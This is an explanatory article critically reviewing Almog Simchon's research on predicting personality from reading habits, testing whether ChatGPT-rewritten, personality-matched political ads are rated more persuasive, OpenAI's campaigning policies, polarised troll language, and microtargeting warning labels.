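# Almog Simchon on the persuasive power of AI-generated political microtargeting

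## Who is Almog Simchon, and how did he match texts to personalities?

Almog Simchon, a computational social psychologist at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Beer-Sheva, Israel, uses data science to study psychological questions. Part of his research is on political microtargeting, the practice of sending people different messages based on data about each of them. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky reported that people rate political ads as slightly more persuasive when the wording suits their personality, and that ChatGPT can write such ads automatically. The software that scored the ads came from a study of Reddit users that Simchon had published the year before, and what the ad experiments can show depends a good deal on what that software measures.

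Simchon was born in Beer-Sheva and earned a bachelor's degree in psychology and cognitive sciences at Ben-Gurion University, a master's in language neurocognition in San Sebastián, Spain, and a doctorate in psychology back at Ben-Gurion, as he recounts in the university's *Dr. Almog Simchon*. He did postdoctoral work at the University of Bristol, where he began publishing with Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist who studies how online information technologies affect human thinking and what this means for democracy, according to the British Academy's *Professor Stephan Lewandowsky FBA*. Simchon returned to Ben-Gurion as a new faculty member in 2023–2024, and the university now lists him as an assistant professor and director of its Computational Social Psychology Lab. His other work includes a dictionary for measuring polarised language, which Simchon, Brady and Van Bavel (2022) used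 to study online trolls in *Troll and divide*. The publication list in Ben-Gurion University's *Almog Simchon* also includes papers on the rhetoric of US congressional speeches and on training people to resist misinformation.

### Personality and the Cambridge Analytica affair

Advertisers have long divided their audiences by age, place or interests. Psychological microtargeting instead uses traits such as personality, which a campaign can't observe directly and has to infer from what people do online. The standard model of personality, the Big Five, scores each person on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, proneness to anxiety and low mood). Simchon's ad experiments used only openness. People high in openness seek out new experiences and examine themselves, while people low in it are more comfortable with the familiar and the traditional.

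Psychological microtargeting became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a London data firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and closed in 2018. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a conference in 2016 that hundreds of thousands of Americans had taken its survey, and that the firm had used their answers to build a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Fox 5 NY's *Can big data analysis swing a political election?* carried the speech and Nix's reasoning that personality drives behaviour, which influences votes.

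There are several reasons to doubt that the firm achieved much this way. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reviewed 700 terabytes of seized and volunteered material. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) judged that the firm had probably exaggerated when it advertised over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans. The firm's models came mostly from free, widely used software libraries. They had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were likely much less accurate for anyone new, and internal messages showed that staff had doubts too. The regulator suspected that some of the data had been used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but could not establish which data or for what part of the campaign. The firm's executives had already admitted to the *New York Times* that the Trump campaign did not use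 their personality techniques, according to Fortune (2018), and the firm told Fox 5 NY that there had not been enough time to go into them deeply.

Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge psychologist who produced the personality scores, estimated in *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018) that they were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%. The scores were more accurate than random guessing, but less accurate than assuming that everyone was average on every trait. Kogan was defending himself before a parliamentary committee and had good reason to play down what he had sold, but his account fits what the regulator found on the firm's servers.

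Simchon partly shares these doubts. In the 2024 paper, Simchon and colleagues write that the firm's claims were most likely exaggerated and that its actual impact is hard to determine. They also write that it was involved in Vote Leave, the official Brexit campaign, but the regulator's letter contradicts this. The ICO found no involvement in the referendum campaign beyond early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that favoured leaving.

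A product may still be possible even if a firm oversold it. In 2015, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found that a computer with access to 300 of a person's Facebook "likes" judged that person's personality more accurately than the person's spouse did. Facebook had registered a patent on inferring personality from users' communications in 2014, but nobody outside the company knows whether or where it uses the method. To address this, Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* that outsiders who cannot inspect the targeting systems could perhaps work backwards from the texts. They could learn what sort of wording attracts what sort of reader, then look for that wording in political ads.

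### Model 1: from what people write to who they are

Earlier researchers had predicted personality from the text people write, but predicting it from the text people read was new. It was also difficult, because most websites leave no public record of who read what. Simchon and colleagues therefore used four Reddit forums devoted to fiction (WritingPrompts, redditserials, nosleep and shortstories). In an ordinary forum it is hard to tell which text a commenter was responding to, but in a fiction forum one user posts a story and others comment underneath. This leaves a public record of both what a commenter read and what they wrote.

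The team sent private messages to 9,475 active members of these forums. About 12% agreed to take part, and 1,105 people completed a Big Five questionnaire and allowed the researchers to collect their Reddit comments. This produced about 695,000 comments from across the site. Participants entered a raffle in which one in ten won a $20 gift card. The researchers collected no demographic information, so we can't tell how closely these volunteers resemble other Reddit users or voters.

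Model 1 learned to predict the questionnaire scores from the comments. It builds on BERT, a language model that Google researchers trained on Wikipedia and books and released in 2018. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so the "bark" of a dog and the "bark" of a tree receive different lists. The team further trained a smaller version of BERT, once for each of the five traits. Each person contributed up to 100 comments; the model made a prediction from each comment and averaged that person's predictions.

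The researchers tested the model on a fifth of the participants, whose data they had kept out of training. The correlation between predicted and measured personality (r, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) averaged 0.33 and was highest for openness, at 0.39. These results are in line with other attempts to predict personality from text, but they leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

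### The reader-personality model: from what people read to who they are

The reader-personality model, called Model 2 in the paper, estimates what personality a text's readers tend to have. Training it needed many more people than the 1,105 volunteers, so the researchers gathered 3.5 million comments by 25,000 users of the fiction forums. They used Model 1 to estimate each user's personality from the comments, and trained Model 2 on those estimates instead of questionnaire scores.

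Next, the team paired users with stories. They used software that rates the emotional tone of text to find stories each user had commented on positively, because they wanted to count people as readers only of stories they had found interesting or enjoyable. They then picked one of these stories at random for each user, so that the most prolific commenters would not dominate. When several users ended up with the same story, the team kept one of those users at random. This left 10,050 user-story pairs.

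The researchers had to convert each story into numbers to use it in a regression, and they did this with BERT, which processes text in twelve successive layers. Earlier research suggests that the lower layers mostly hold information about single words, the middle ones about grammar, and the top ones about meaning in context. The researchers took layers 11 and 12 and averaged each layer's output over the whole text, which gave 768 numbers per layer and 1,536 per story. Together these numbers record how the text is written and what it is about, though no single number has a plain meaning such as "sadness" or "long sentences".

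The prediction itself is a weighted sum:

predicted trait = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₅₃₆x₁₅₃₆

Here the x's are a story's 1,536 numbers and the b's are weights the model learns. With so many weights and only about 10,000 examples, ordinary regression would fit a lot of noise. The team therefore used an elastic net, a form of regression that adds a penalty for large weights to the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The added penalty shrinks all the weights and sets many to exactly zero. The finished model consists of one such regression for each trait, and anyone can run it on text unrelated to Reddit.

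### How accurate is it?

Simchon and colleagues tested the reader-personality model in two ways. In cross-validation, they split the 10,050 pairs into five parts and predicted each part using a model trained on the other four. The average correlation was 0.13, but the target was Model 1's estimate of each user, which is itself only weakly related to the user's real personality. The second, harder test used the 939 original volunteers for whom the researchers had both a questionnaire score and a record of stories read. The average correlation in this test fell to 0.05.

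| Trait | Model 1 against questionnaire | Reader-personality model against Model 1's estimates | Reader-personality model against questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Neuroticism | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Agreeableness | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Extraversion | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Only the correlations for openness and neuroticism are reliably above zero in the last column. The 95% confidence interval is 0.04 to 0.17 for openness and 0.05 to 0.18 for neuroticism. With 939 people, a correlation of 0.10 is about three standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation even allowing for five tests.

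The drop from 0.13 to 0.05 is roughly what the design should produce. If a story contains no information about its reader beyond what Model 1 captures, the two correlations multiply. For openness, 0.39 × 0.15 is about 0.06. Over all five traits the products average 0.04, close to the observed 0.05. The researchers also tried skipping Model 1 and training directly on the volunteers' questionnaires, but this did worse, probably because a thousand people are too few.

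A correlation of 0.10 means that the text a person has read accounts for about 1% of the variation in openness between people, because the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the model places a story in the upper half for openness, its reader has about a 53% chance of also being in the upper half, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

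The model also predicts absolute levels of openness poorly. Its predictions typically missed the volunteers' questionnaire scores by 15.7 points, more than twice Model 1's error of 7.3, which suggests that they are too high or too low overall. The model can still rank texts from less to more "open", and the later ad experiments use standardised scores, which preserve this ranking but remove the absolute level.

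Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are small but argue that small effects can matter at scale. This may be true for a campaign, since a slight edge can add up over millions of messages, but it is less help to a person who wants to know about the one ad on their screen. The researchers are also reassured that the model picks out quite different words for "liberal" and "conservative" personalities, which they derived from the Big Five scores. That argument is weak because any formula that ranks texts will have different words in its highest- and lowest-ranked texts, whether or not the ranking tracks anything about readers.

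### Do people see what the model sees?

A test on real political ads provides a better defence. The team collected over 1,500 ads shown to UK Facebook users between December 2019 and December 2021 and scored the wording of each for openness. They chose openness because the model predicted it comparatively well and it is easy to explain to a layperson. They took 20 ads from the top tenth of the scores and 20 from the bottom tenth, and asked 50 people in the UK to judge how much openness each ad conveyed. These people rated the high-scoring ads clearly higher (b = 0.7, p < 0.001).

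This result is meaningful because the reader-personality model was trained on amateur horror stories and serials, not on political ads. When the researchers looked for the words associated with high and low predictions, they found that Model 1 relied on subject matter, such as video games, family life and swearing, while the reader-personality model relied on pronouns and other function words. This may partly explain the result, since that kind of style carries over from one subject to another more easily than content does.

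But the judges said only whether an ad sounded open. Persuasion depends on whether open people prefer such an ad, and the 2023 study's only evidence for that is a correlation of 0.10. The test also used only ads the model scored in the top and bottom tenths. Human judges may well agree with the model about those ads but disagree about the 80% in between, where most advertising falls.

### A good fit is not proof of targeting

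Simchon and colleagues envisioned using this in a browser extension that would gradually learn its user's personality and alert them when a political ad seemed tailored to it. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues later tested similar warnings in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025). How people respond to an alert is a separate question from what would trigger it.

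The model can estimate whether a text resembles those that open readers tend to choose. Combining this with an estimate of the user's own openness gives a measure of fit. But targeting is an advertiser's decision about who sees an ad, and the ad's wording doesn't reveal that decision. An ad for a new party that promises to break with the old politics may suit an open reader perfectly even if it was shown to the whole country. If the extension flagged the best-fitting tenth of all the ads a user sees, it would flag one ad in ten even on a platform where nobody had ever targeted anyone by personality.

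It would also miss campaigns that pick their audience by age, postcode or past votes, and those that target by personality through pictures or music, because neither kind leaves a trace in the match between wording and personality. To establish targeting, an investigator would need to know which people received each version of an ad and on what criteria, and the platforms hold that information. Simchon and colleagues call for audits of the algorithms that gather personal data and permit targeting. Until such audits exist, they see reverse engineering from the text as the only tool open to scientists.

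## Are ads matched to personality more persuasive, and can ChatGPT write them?

The 2023 Reddit study produced software that ranks ads by how open their likely readers are, but it did not show whether open people find the high-ranking ads more convincing. Simchon and colleagues tested this in 2024 with four online experiments, two using real Facebook ads and two using ads rewritten by AI. In all four, people rated ads that suited their personality slightly higher, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance for one of the AI systems.

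### Real Facebook ads

For studies 1a and 1b, the team picked ten of the UK Facebook ads it had collected for the 2023 study. It recruited 440 people in the UK for 1a and about 800 for 1b through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants saw each ad in Facebook's format and rated it from 1 to 5 on six items that measure perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive people say a message is. Carrella and colleagues, who used similar items a year later, give two examples: "Overall, I like this ad" and "I would click on this link after seeing the ad". Participants then answered 12 questions that measure openness.

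The researchers then calculated how badly each ad fitted each person:

mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below average, and the bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. The paper calls this the matching score, although a higher value means a worse match. A regression predicted the ratings from the mismatch, the person's openness and the ad's openness. It also included a separate baseline for each person and each ad, because some people rate everything highly and some ads appeal to nearly everyone.

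The coefficient for mismatch was −0.07 in study 1a and −0.08 in study 1b (p < 0.001 in both). If a person one standard deviation above average in openness sees an ad one standard deviation below average, the mismatch is 2, and the predicted rating in study 1b is 0.16 points lower than for a perfectly matched ad with the same general appeal. This assumes that the coefficients are in points on the 1–5 scale, which fits the paper's later use of its midpoint, 3, as a cutoff.

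### Ads rewritten by GPT-3 and ChatGPT

As far as the researchers knew, nobody had written the real ads to suit a particular personality. A campaign that wanted to target people this way would need several versions of each ad, so the team had large language models write them, using GPT-3 in study 2a and ChatGPT in study 2b (the February 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, now several generations old).

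The team gave ChatGPT a short definition of openness, then asked it to rephrase an ad to appeal to people either high or low in the trait. They told it not to oversell, but to make the ad "slightly more persuasive" to that group. They generated each version only once because they expected random differences between outputs to matter little.

In Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*, the team described two versions of this ad: "Vaccines should be available to everyone, everywhere. Tell Boris Johnson to take action." The high-openness version began "Experience the extraordinary and join the global movement for universal access to vaccines!" and asked readers to sign up. The low-openness version began "Protect yourself and your family. Get your vaccines and stay safe." It then recommended "the traditional approach" and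 ended with the appeal to Johnson.

The rewriting changed the message as well as the style. The original and the high-openness version are about global access to vaccines, while the low-openness version is a call to get vaccinated and no longer explains what Johnson should do. A campaign for global access might not want to run that version, even if it suited its readers well.

The researchers checked the rewrites by scoring them with the reader-personality model. The high-openness versions scored higher on average. The difference was tiny for GPT-3 (d = 0.07, where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation) and much larger for ChatGPT (d = 0.51). If the differences follow a bell curve, the high-openness version outscored its partner in about 53% of GPT-3's pairs and 69% of ChatGPT's. The researchers also had people rate a smaller sample, and they repeated the software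 check using Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with similar results.

For each AI system, the team then chose the ten pairs with the largest difference in scores and showed them to about 800 people. Each person saw one version of each ad, chosen at random.

| Study | Ads | People | Coefficient for mismatch | 95% confidence interval | Predicted loss at a mismatch of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Real Facebook ads | 440 | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 | 0.14 points |
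| 1b | Real Facebook ads | about 800 | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 | 0.16 points |
| 2a | Rewritten by GPT-3 | about 800 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.0003 | 0.02 points |
| 2b | Rewritten by ChatGPT | about 800 | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.06 points |

The GPT-3 result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), while the ChatGPT result was significant (p < 0.001). Simchon and colleagues describe ChatGPT as the more powerful model, but it was also given a different prompt, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model. Both results come from about the best 1% of the pairs. A campaign could run the same software and throw away the weak pairs too, so this selection is less of a problem than it sounds.

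ChatGPT's ads showed less than half the effect of the real ones, possibly because the real ads promoted different causes. Open people lean left on average, so they may have preferred some of the high-scoring ads because they agreed with them. The regression adjusts for an ad being popular with everyone, but not for open people liking it because of its politics. Study 2b is the better test of tailored wording because rewriting the same ad in two ways removes much of this problem. The effect may also have been smaller because ChatGPT's versions differed less from each other than ten unrelated ads do.

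### The missing generic message

According to the paper's abstract, personalised ads are more effective than "nonpersonalized ads". None of the four studies quite tested this. In studies 1a and 1b, people rated ads that suited them more or less well. In 2a and 2b, they rated a high-openness or a low-openness version of an ad, but never the original that ChatGPT had started from. The team's article for Scientific American is more accurate, since it compares ads that matched people's personality with ads that mismatched it.

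The difference matters to a campaign deciding whether to tailor its ads. Suppose people rate the original ad at 3.00, the matched version at 3.00 and the mismatched version at 2.94. The experiment would show an advantage of 0.06 for matching, but only because mismatching made the ad worse. The campaign would gain nothing by replacing its original ad with the matched version.

The paper's formula gives a rough estimate of how much tailoring might add. Suppose openness follows a bell curve and a campaign has two versions of an ad, one standard deviation above and below average. If it sends them out at random, the average mismatch is 1.17 standard deviations. If it sends each person the closer version, the average falls to 0.54. A single ad of average openness, sent to everyone, has an average mismatch of 0.80. With ChatGPT's coefficient of −0.03, tailoring would beat random sending by about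 0.02 points and the single ad by less than 0.01. This assumes the formula is accurate, and a real generic ad could do better or worse.

Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier experiments found tailored ads no more persuasive than generic ones. They judge that recent evidence favors tailoring, and cite a review in which tailoring messages to their audience had an average effect of r = 0.17. Testing this directly requires a group that sees the generic message. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) included such a group in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*.

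### Does a higher rating mean a changed mind?

The experiments also did not measure attitude change, since participants were not asked what they thought about vaccines, or any other issue, before and after seeing an ad. The researchers defend their use of self-reports by arguing that clicks are a good measure for selling products, whereas they wanted to know whether people endorse ideas, and that other studies of tailored persuasion have used self-reports successfully. They also cite a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007), which found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people say messages are and their attitudes or intentions.

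*Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) objects that this kind of evidence, a correlation between individuals' scores, cannot establish which of two messages works better. For example, a party's supporters may rate all its ads highly and be easily moved by them, while its opponents rate them lower and are harder to move. That would produce a strong correlation across individuals even if people rated ad A above ad B while ad B changed more minds. Simchon's experiments depend on comparing ads.

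Carrella and colleagues, including Simchon, answered this objection in 2025. They cited a study of anti-vaping ads in which people who initially found the ads more persuasive were less susceptible to vaping much later. They also noted that their own scale includes attitudes and intentions, such as liking an ad or being willing to click on it. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) gives some support for measuring these. It compared results from 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

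The ratings are reasonable evidence that people prefer ads that match their personality, but weaker evidence that those ads would change their views. A person can like an ad for universal vaccine access and still oppose paying for that access.

### How firm are the numbers?

Each person rated ten ads on six items, and the regression treats all 60 answers as separate observations, so a study of 440 people has 26,348 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information). But one person's six answers about the same ad are not independent. Someone who supports the cause will probably give higher answers on all six items, and the mismatch is the same for each.

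If the six answers were exact copies, the true standard errors would be about 2.4 times as large (the square root of six). The real-ad results would still be significant, with the t-value falling from 7.4 to 3.0 in study 1a and from 12.9 to 5.3 in study 1b, above the usual threshold of about 2. The t-value for ChatGPT's ads would fall from 4.25 to 1.7, which is not significant. The answers are surely not exact copies, so the ChatGPT result may well hold, but it is much less secure than p < 0.001 suggests.

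The first two studies also used only ten ads each, and the others used ten pairs each. The regression assumes that a mismatch matters equally for every ad, so one or two unusual ads could have a large influence. In their 2025 experiments, Carrella and colleagues let the effect of targeting vary between ads and between people. Targeted ads kept their advantage, but the margin of error was wide, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.37 points in the first study.

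The researchers preregistered some of the studies, meaning that they publicly filed their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives a good result. They had planned to divide the ads into high and low openness, but used the continuous mismatch score instead because it made the model simpler. The change is sensible in itself, since splitting ads into two groups discards information, and they report that the planned analyses gave broadly similar results.

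It is less clear whether they preregistered the ChatGPT study. The paper lists 1a, 2b and 2a as preregistered, then says in the next sentence that 2b was not. The first "2b" is probably a slip for 1b, which would mean that 2b, the only study with a significant AI result, was not preregistered. However, a later presentation by Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues, *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, describes all four studies as preregistered.

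### From ratings to votes

To show what such small effects could mean, Simchon and colleagues simulated 100,000 responses, counting a person as persuaded if their rating passed 3, the midpoint of the scale. Going from the median mismatch to a perfect match persuaded another 2,490 people per 100,000, and going from the worst match to the best persuaded another 11,405.

The paper's main text does not specify which study's coefficient went into the simulation, but the result fits the coefficient for the real ads. In the 2025 experiments, average ratings were about 2.7 with a standard deviation of about 1.26. If ratings follow a bell curve with those values, a shift of 0.01 points moves about 0.3% of them above 3. The median mismatch is around 1, so study 1b's coefficient gives a shift of about 0.08 points, which moves roughly 2,500 people above 3. ChatGPT's coefficient would move about 930.

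The figure of 11,405 applies to very few people. It is more than four times the first figure, so the worst match must be off by more than four standard deviations, as when someone at the very bottom of the openness scale sees an ad written for adventurous people.

Even 930 is probably too high. A campaign with two versions of an ad can't match everyone perfectly, and a person of average openness is equally far from both. The researchers measured openness with questionnaires, but a campaign would have to guess it. If its guesses were as good as those the 2023 software made from Reddit comments (a correlation of 0.39), the campaign would keep only about two fifths of the benefit.

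A bigger problem is how the simulation defines "persuaded". It counts someone whose rating goes from 2.96 to 3.04, but not someone whose rating goes from 1.5 to 2.5. Neither has necessarily changed their mind about anything, let alone their vote. To change their vote, a person would have to notice the ad among everything else on their screen, shift their view of a party or candidate, be close enough to switching for that shift to matter, and still hold the new view on election day. The experiments provide no evidence about any of these conditions.

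The researchers mainly argue that even a small effect could change an election result, because elections are often decided by fractions of a percentage point. Tim Bernard (2024), in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*, made the same point about US swing states. A 0.9% shift in votes could decide a close election, but reaching more people does not increase that percentage, and opposing campaigns can use the same tools. The argument works only if a better rating produces votes at roughly the rate in the simulation.

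Lewandowsky and colleagues also defend small effects by comparing them with those of common medicines. They cite correlations of r = 0.11 for antihistamines and a runny nose, and r = 0.14 for ibuprofen and pain. Converted to the same measure, the ad effects are smaller, at about 0.06 in study 1b and 0.02 for ChatGPT. Pain relief is also the outcome people want from ibuprofen, whereas a campaign needs people to do more than rate its ad highly.

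The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* also argues that voters already see so many messages during elections that extra content adds little and is unlikely to have strong direct effects on their preferences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* adds that reaching a target audience is hard in the first place. The best reply for Simchon's side is that if AI makes a second version of an ad almost free, a campaign might use it even for a very small gain.

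### What else makes an ad persuasive?

In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford replotted the 2024 data to compare matching with other influences on the ratings. The largest differences by far were between people, some of whom found the ads in general much more persuasive than others did. Differences between ads were smaller, but still far larger than the effect of matching. Stafford accepts that matching may have some effect, but doubts that it is large enough to worry about or to justify the paper's term "manipulation machine". He advises campaigners to look for ads that persuade everyone.

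A campaign can't do much about the differences between people, so comparing ads is more useful. But that comparison is limited because the ads in studies 1a and 1b came from different advertisers, and a campaign can't swap its cause for a more popular one. Finding the best ad for a given cause is also difficult. Stafford himself cites research by political scientist David Broockman and colleagues, who found that political professionals are no better than the public at predicting which messages will persuade. A campaign would have to test its ads on voters to find the good ones, but it can get a high-openness version from a language model in seconds.

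## What misuse does Simchon warn of, and do warning labels help?

Simchon and colleagues describe a system in which a language model rewrites political messages and the reader-personality model checks the results. They call it a "manipulation machine", a term Stafford disputes, and warn that it could exploit people's individual vulnerabilities "without requiring human input". Simchon and Lewandowsky repeated the warning in a February 2024 opinion article for Scientific American.

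Targeting small groups of voters used to take a lot of money and expertise, but Simchon and his colleagues argue in Scientific American that AI has made it cheap enough for dishonest campaigns and foreign adversaries. They also expect targeting to work with people's values, biases and social identities, not only their personality. Participants in the experiments agreed to a personality assessment, but voters probably wouldn't be asked. In the 2024 paper, the researchers add that although anyone can now write targeted ads, those who can deliver them to very large populations will benefit most.

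Secrecy is the other main concern. If only the sender and the recipient see a message, opponents can't answer it, and a party can promise different things to different voters. Carrella and colleagues also mention allegations that the 2016 Trump campaign showed African-American voters ads about Hillary Clinton's past remarks to discourage them from voting.

The warning about cost is the best supported, since ChatGPT can rewrite an ad in seconds. But the phrase "without requiring human input" is an overstatement, because people wrote the original ads and the prompts, and a real campaign would also have to find out voters' personalities and pay to reach each group. The experiments didn't test contradictory promises, which a party could make to different age groups or towns without AI or personality data.

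### Did OpenAI allow this?

In the 2024 paper, Simchon and colleagues write that rewriting text for microtargeting did not violate OpenAI's usage policies, so ChatGPT had no built-in safeguards against it. They add that advertisers and campaign managers therefore had access to the technology.

Simchon's team was wrong about OpenAI's policy on political campaigns. They used the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), updated that month, already prohibited "political campaigning or lobbying". OpenAI revised the rule in March. When the paper came out in January 2024, the rule prohibited "generating campaign materials personalized to or targeted at specific demographics", as quoted by Mozilla (2024). Two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2024) had announced that nobody could use its tools to build applications for political campaigning until it knew more about how well they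 worked for personalised persuasion, which it was still studying.

It is less clear whether the researchers' own rewriting broke OpenAI's policies. They describe the ads they gave ChatGPT as public health messages, and Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that an OpenAI employee had named disease-prevention campaigns as an example of acceptable use. Personality is also not a demographic in the usual sense. But neither point would excuse a campaign manager trying to win votes.

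They were closer to the truth about safeguards. OpenAI said in 2023 that it was building software to flag requests for large amounts of campaign text, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. Yet in January 2024, a Mozilla researcher with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription produced personalised ads for the US election in about five minutes. OpenAI did sometimes enforce its rules, and banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). It also warned academics who were generating political speeches, and they reproduced the warning in *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024).

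The current rules are more explicit. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and profiling people by personal traits. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* rules out personalised campaign ads and messages for separate groups of voters, even if a person reviews them first. It defines campaigning as messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The vaccine ad would fall outside that definition, although its appeal to Boris Johnson might count as lobbying.

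None of this binds a campaign that uses another company's model or runs an open one on its own computers, as Bernard pointed out in 2024.

### What Simchon found about state-run trolls

Simchon had already studied foreign influence campaigns in *Troll and divide*, which came out in March 2022, before ChatGPT. It is about the language used by trolls, which are social media accounts linked here to the Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan governments. It doesn't involve AI-written messages or microtargeting.

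To measure polarised language, Simchon and colleagues built a dictionary of 205 words. They started with about 25,000 tweets from 2015 on three divisive topics. Some had spread only within one political side, while others had also reached the other. Using 80% of the tweets, they looked for words associated with staying on one side. They removed unsuitable words by hand, used software to add words that appear in similar contexts, and then trimmed the list again. The final list includes "corruption", "kill" and "stupid", but also "people". A text's score is the percentage of its words that are in the dictionary.

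The researchers checked the dictionary in four ways:

- In the 20% of tweets they had held back, those that stayed on one side scored 6.7% on average, and the others 4.4% (d = 0.27).
- In tweets about Black Lives Matter, a topic not used to build the dictionary, the scores were 5.5% and 4.8% (d = 0.13).
- On Reddit, left-wing and right-wing forums scored about 2.5%, compared with 1.0% for a random set of popular forums (d = 0.31).
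- Over 50 days in early 2020, tweets about COVID-19 scored higher when Democrats and Republicans differed more in how worried they were about it (r = 0.45).

However, a Reddit forum for neutral, respectful political discussion scored 2.2%, almost as high as the partisan forums (d = 0.04). On Reddit, at least, the dictionary seems to detect political talk much better than it detects hostility.

The researchers first compared trolls with a random sample of American Twitter users. Russian trolls used more polarised language than these users (d = 0.17), as did Iranian (d = 0.13) and Venezuelan trolls (d = 0.07). Because the random sample may tweet less about politics, the researchers also compared the Russian trolls with Americans who used the same political hashtags. The gap was larger (d = 0.30), so the choice of topic probably doesn't explain it.

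Each polarised word in a Russian troll's tweet was associated with 72% more retweets, or 61% more after adjusting for follower count. For Americans using the same hashtags, the figure was 39%. Simchon and colleagues call this evidence that polarised language "is indeed polarizing", but they later acknowledge that their methods can't establish causation.

A retweet doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and political messages spread mostly among people who already agree with them. The retweet counts also don't show who retweeted, and some of those accounts could have been other trolls. Even if polarised wording attracts retweets, the trolls may only have given angry people something to share. Russian trolls' language became more polarised over the period studied, but ordinary American users' language did not. The researchers also cite a study that followed over 1,200 American Twitter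 users for a month in 2017. Few of them interacted with Russian trolls, and those who did showed no change in their partisan attitudes.

*Troll and divide* is therefore good evidence that hostile states try to inflame American politics, but not that they succeed.

### Testing a warning

In the 2024 paper, Simchon and colleagues returned to their idea of alerting people to ads that fit their personality suspiciously well. They had some reason to be optimistic, since earlier research had found that ads can become much less effective when people learn that the advertiser used their data in ways they find unacceptable. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested the idea in three experiments, published in 2025.

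They recruited people whose openness scores were in the top or bottom 30%, so it would be clear which ads suited them. Each person rated 15 real Facebook ads, shown without pictures or the advertiser's name. Ten were "targeted" to match the person's openness, and five were "non-targeted". A popup covered five randomly chosen targeted ads until the person closed it. In studies 2a and 2b, it warned that the ad seemed "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably due to psychological microtargeting.

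In study 1, the popup explained microtargeting and its dangers. For study 2a, the researchers moved the explanation to the instructions and checked that participants had understood it. They also removed government advice, such as COVID-19 guidance, to avoid casting suspicion on sound recommendations. Study 2b repeated 2a with people who had never taken part in the group's experiments.

| Study | People | Non-targeted ads compared with targeted ads | Targeted ads with a popup compared with those without | Share of the targeting advantage removed |
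|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | −0.215 | −0.026 | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | −0.149 | −0.033 | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | −0.171 | −0.063 | 37% |

The differences are in points on the 1–5 scale. Targeted ads did better in all three studies, though "non-targeted" again means ads that matched the person poorly, not generic messages. The popup's effect was statistically significant only in study 2b, and only barely (p = 0.046).

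### Is the effect practically zero?

Carrella and colleagues conclude that the popups had "no meaningful impact". They base this on equivalence tests, which treat an effect as too small to matter if its whole confidence interval falls within a chosen margin around zero. They used their software's default margin of a tenth of a standard deviation, or 0.126 points, and the popup effect fell within it in all three studies. They had not preregistered these tests.

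The margin for counting an effect as practically zero is too wide for this question. In study 2a, targeted ads had an advantage of only 0.149 points, so a popup could have removed over four fifths of it and still counted as having practically no effect. In study 2b, the popup removed about a third of the advantage, which seems meaningful if the advantage itself is worth worrying about.

The same margin would also undermine the 2024 paper, since the effect for ChatGPT's ads (0.06 points at a mismatch of 2) is much smaller than the margin. If effects that small matter at scale, as Simchon and colleagues argue, a warning shown to millions of people could matter too.

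The studies were also designed to detect a fairly large effect. The researchers calculated that they had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% drop in ratings, or about 0.14 points, which would be most of the targeting advantage in every study. They had a much lower chance of detecting the effect of a popup that removed a quarter of that advantage.

Averaging the three studies, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a popup effect of about −0.04 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to −0.003), about a quarter the size of the average targeting advantage. The calculation is rough, partly because some people may have taken part in both of the first two studies, but it suggests that the popups helped a little. The narrower claim in the paper's title, that warnings fail to *eliminate* the advantage, is more accurate than the paper's claim that they had no meaningful impact.

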